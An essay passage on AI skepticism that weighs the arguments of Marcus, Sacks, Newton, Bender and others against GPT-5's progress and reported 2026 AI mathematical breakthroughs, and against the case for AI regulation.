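Sacks acknowledged that AI was still making strong progress, and according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he admitted that the situation "could change". His evidence counted only against the scenario in which a single company pulls far ahead of the rest. It had no bearing on Marcus's worry about unreliable products or on the danger that someone might use a model to build a weapon. Sacks was pleased that five American companies were competing vigorously, but a safety advocate would see that competition as a race that gives companies a reason to cut corners.

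Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* replied that GPT-5 was on trend. METR measures the length of software tasks an AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, and GPT-5 fell exactly on the existing exponential curve. The article said the worst effect of the botched launch might be to give people like Sacks "a false sense of security". It also conceded that METR's graph might overstate the models' usefulness, since METR had just found that AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without cleaning it up.

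Marcus had addressed this use of skepticism eight months earlier in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, which also complained about letting "a fox like David Sacks guard the henhouse". He said he would bet heavily that returns on language models were diminishing, but "I wouldn't bet the entire species on it." If there was even a 5% chance that he was wrong, he argued, governments should start preparing at once. He added that a slowdown would not last forever and that a global treaty could take a decade to negotiate.

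That is a good answer to Sacks, because it separates a forecast from a decision. A homeowner can think a fire unlikely and still buy insurance. But a politician looking for a reason to do nothing will quote the forecast and ignore the advice to prepare, and Marcus can't prevent that. It isn't clear how much difference this made here, since the Trump administration opposed strict AI rules well before GPT-5, and the fight in Congress over the ten-year moratorium had ended in July.

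### Newton and the "phony comforts" of skepticism

Marcus replied in December 2024 to Casey Newton, a technology journalist who had just published an essay on the "phony comforts" of AI skepticism. Newton argued that it is fun to say AI "is fake and sucks", but that evidence was mounting that it was "real and dangerous". He conceded that Marcus didn't quite hold the first view, but complained that Marcus's arguments were "extremely useful to those who believe that AI is fake and sucks" because they made that belief academically respectable.

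Marcus compared Newton's argument to saying that Taylor Swift doesn't endorse murder but that some murderers probably like her music. The comparison is a little unfair to Newton, because NetChoice did cite research on the limits of language models when it asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. Newton described a real political effect, but it has no bearing on whether Marcus's claims are true.

Marcus's more serious answer was that Newton had set up a false choice, since AI can be both overrated and dangerous. He said he had always expected AGI to come eventually. He also thought it odd to accuse skeptics of comforting anybody, since most of them spent their time documenting risks. The two men agreed on much, including that AI needed its own regulator.

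One part of the reply is less convincing now than when it was written. In 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had written that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, had trouble with causality and with physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning. Newer models could handle their published examples, but Marcus thought the models might have seen the answers in training. "All that's still true," he wrote of the general weaknesses, and none of them had been "remotely robustly solved".

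### What the mathematics of 2026 refuted

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Anthropic said its model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

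| Skeptical claim | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Language models can't do serious mathematical reasoning | Refuted, at least for systems that also use tools such as proof checkers |
| They offer nothing that people couldn't find elsewhere | Refuted |
| Returns on language models are diminishing "now or very soon" (Marcus, 2024) | Hard to defend, since progress sped up |
| Nobody can guarantee that a system will be honest or harmless | Stands |
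| AI companies won't earn back what they have spent | Undecided |

The second claim mattered in the fight over SB 1047. The reader who called that bill "silly" had said that language models only repeat what is already available. But a model that proves an open problem has produced something new, because there was no proof to look up. This doesn't show that models can design new weapons, which takes laboratory work as well as ideas. But a skeptic can no longer rule that out by arguing that models only repeat their training data.

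Marcus can still defend part of the first claim. He has long said that language models need help from systems that follow strict rules, and a proof checker is such a system. But a checker only tests whether a proof is valid. The ideas came from the models, which many skeptics had thought impossible.

The claim about reliability still holds because failed attempts at a proof can be discarded. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem each time it tries, and makes 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.996%, and a checker can reject the failures. An agent that makes 1,000 bank transfers and gets 99% of them right is far more accurate per attempt, but it gets about ten wrong, and there may be nothing to catch those errors before customers lose money. An AI can therefore be both brilliant and unreliable, much as Marcus says, although he would put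 less emphasis on its brilliance.

Failed attempts matter less in hacking and mathematics than in banking. An attacker can try a thousand ways into a computer system, needs only one to work, and can usually tell when one has. Unreliability therefore gives little protection against that kind of misuse. This should worry a skeptic who expected clumsy AI to be harmless, and it strengthens Marcus's case for regulation even as his forecasts look worse.

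A senator who remembers a skeptic saying that language models can't reason may discount what the same witness says about reliability, even though the two claims are separate. Marcus faces less of this risk than most skeptics because some of his warnings came true, including the one he gave the Senate in 2023 about AI agents and computer security.

### What skeptics say now

Apart from Marcus, most of the critics have not answered the mathematical results directly. They tend to say that AI's abilities were never the main issue. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (January 2026), Bender rejected the charge that people like her were in denial. She wrote that she and Hanna were refusing a framing shared by AI's boosters and doomers, not refusing to take part in the conversation. They wanted to talk about the industry's power and about rules on data and labor. When the business professor Ethan Mollick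 asked critics to help set AI the hardest possible tests, Bender answered that it was not her job to do the companies' testing for them.

A critic is entitled to refuse to say what an AI system would have to do to change her mind, but then outsiders have no way to check her low opinion of it.

In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender told KIRO 7 that regulators should attend to "real harms" to the environment, workers, education and healthcare (*UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage*, 2026). She feared that the industry's new money would help steer officials toward hypothetical dangers instead.

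Other skeptics still argue about usefulness or money. The journalist Ed Zitron asked in January what AI's widespread use had actually achieved, and suggested that some engineers did "some stuff faster". Another journalist, Matthew Zeitlin, replied that this described higher productivity, and that skeptics kept changing their standards. The LPE Project, a group that studies law and political economy, warns of a financial bubble, as Marcus does. It complains that politicians such as Sanders criticize AI's effects while accepting the industry's claim that a revolution is near.

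In *Deconstructing AI Hype* (2026), Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a case against the industry that doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. He argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and money in the industry, spreads AI quickly through society and leaves the public little say, "not because it misdescribes AI". He thinks the usual remedy, teaching people what AI can and can't do, misses the point. He wants campaigners to attack the legitimacy of those who promote AI and to build enough collective power to force a different course.

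Anyone can accept that argument, even someone who expects superintelligence next year. It also avoids a problem with Bender's, which describes people losing their jobs "because their boss says a machine can do their job". Exposing the hype might save the job if the boss is wrong, since the company will eventually notice that the work is going badly. But if the machine can do the job, the worker needs a union or a law, and explaining the limits of language models won't help.
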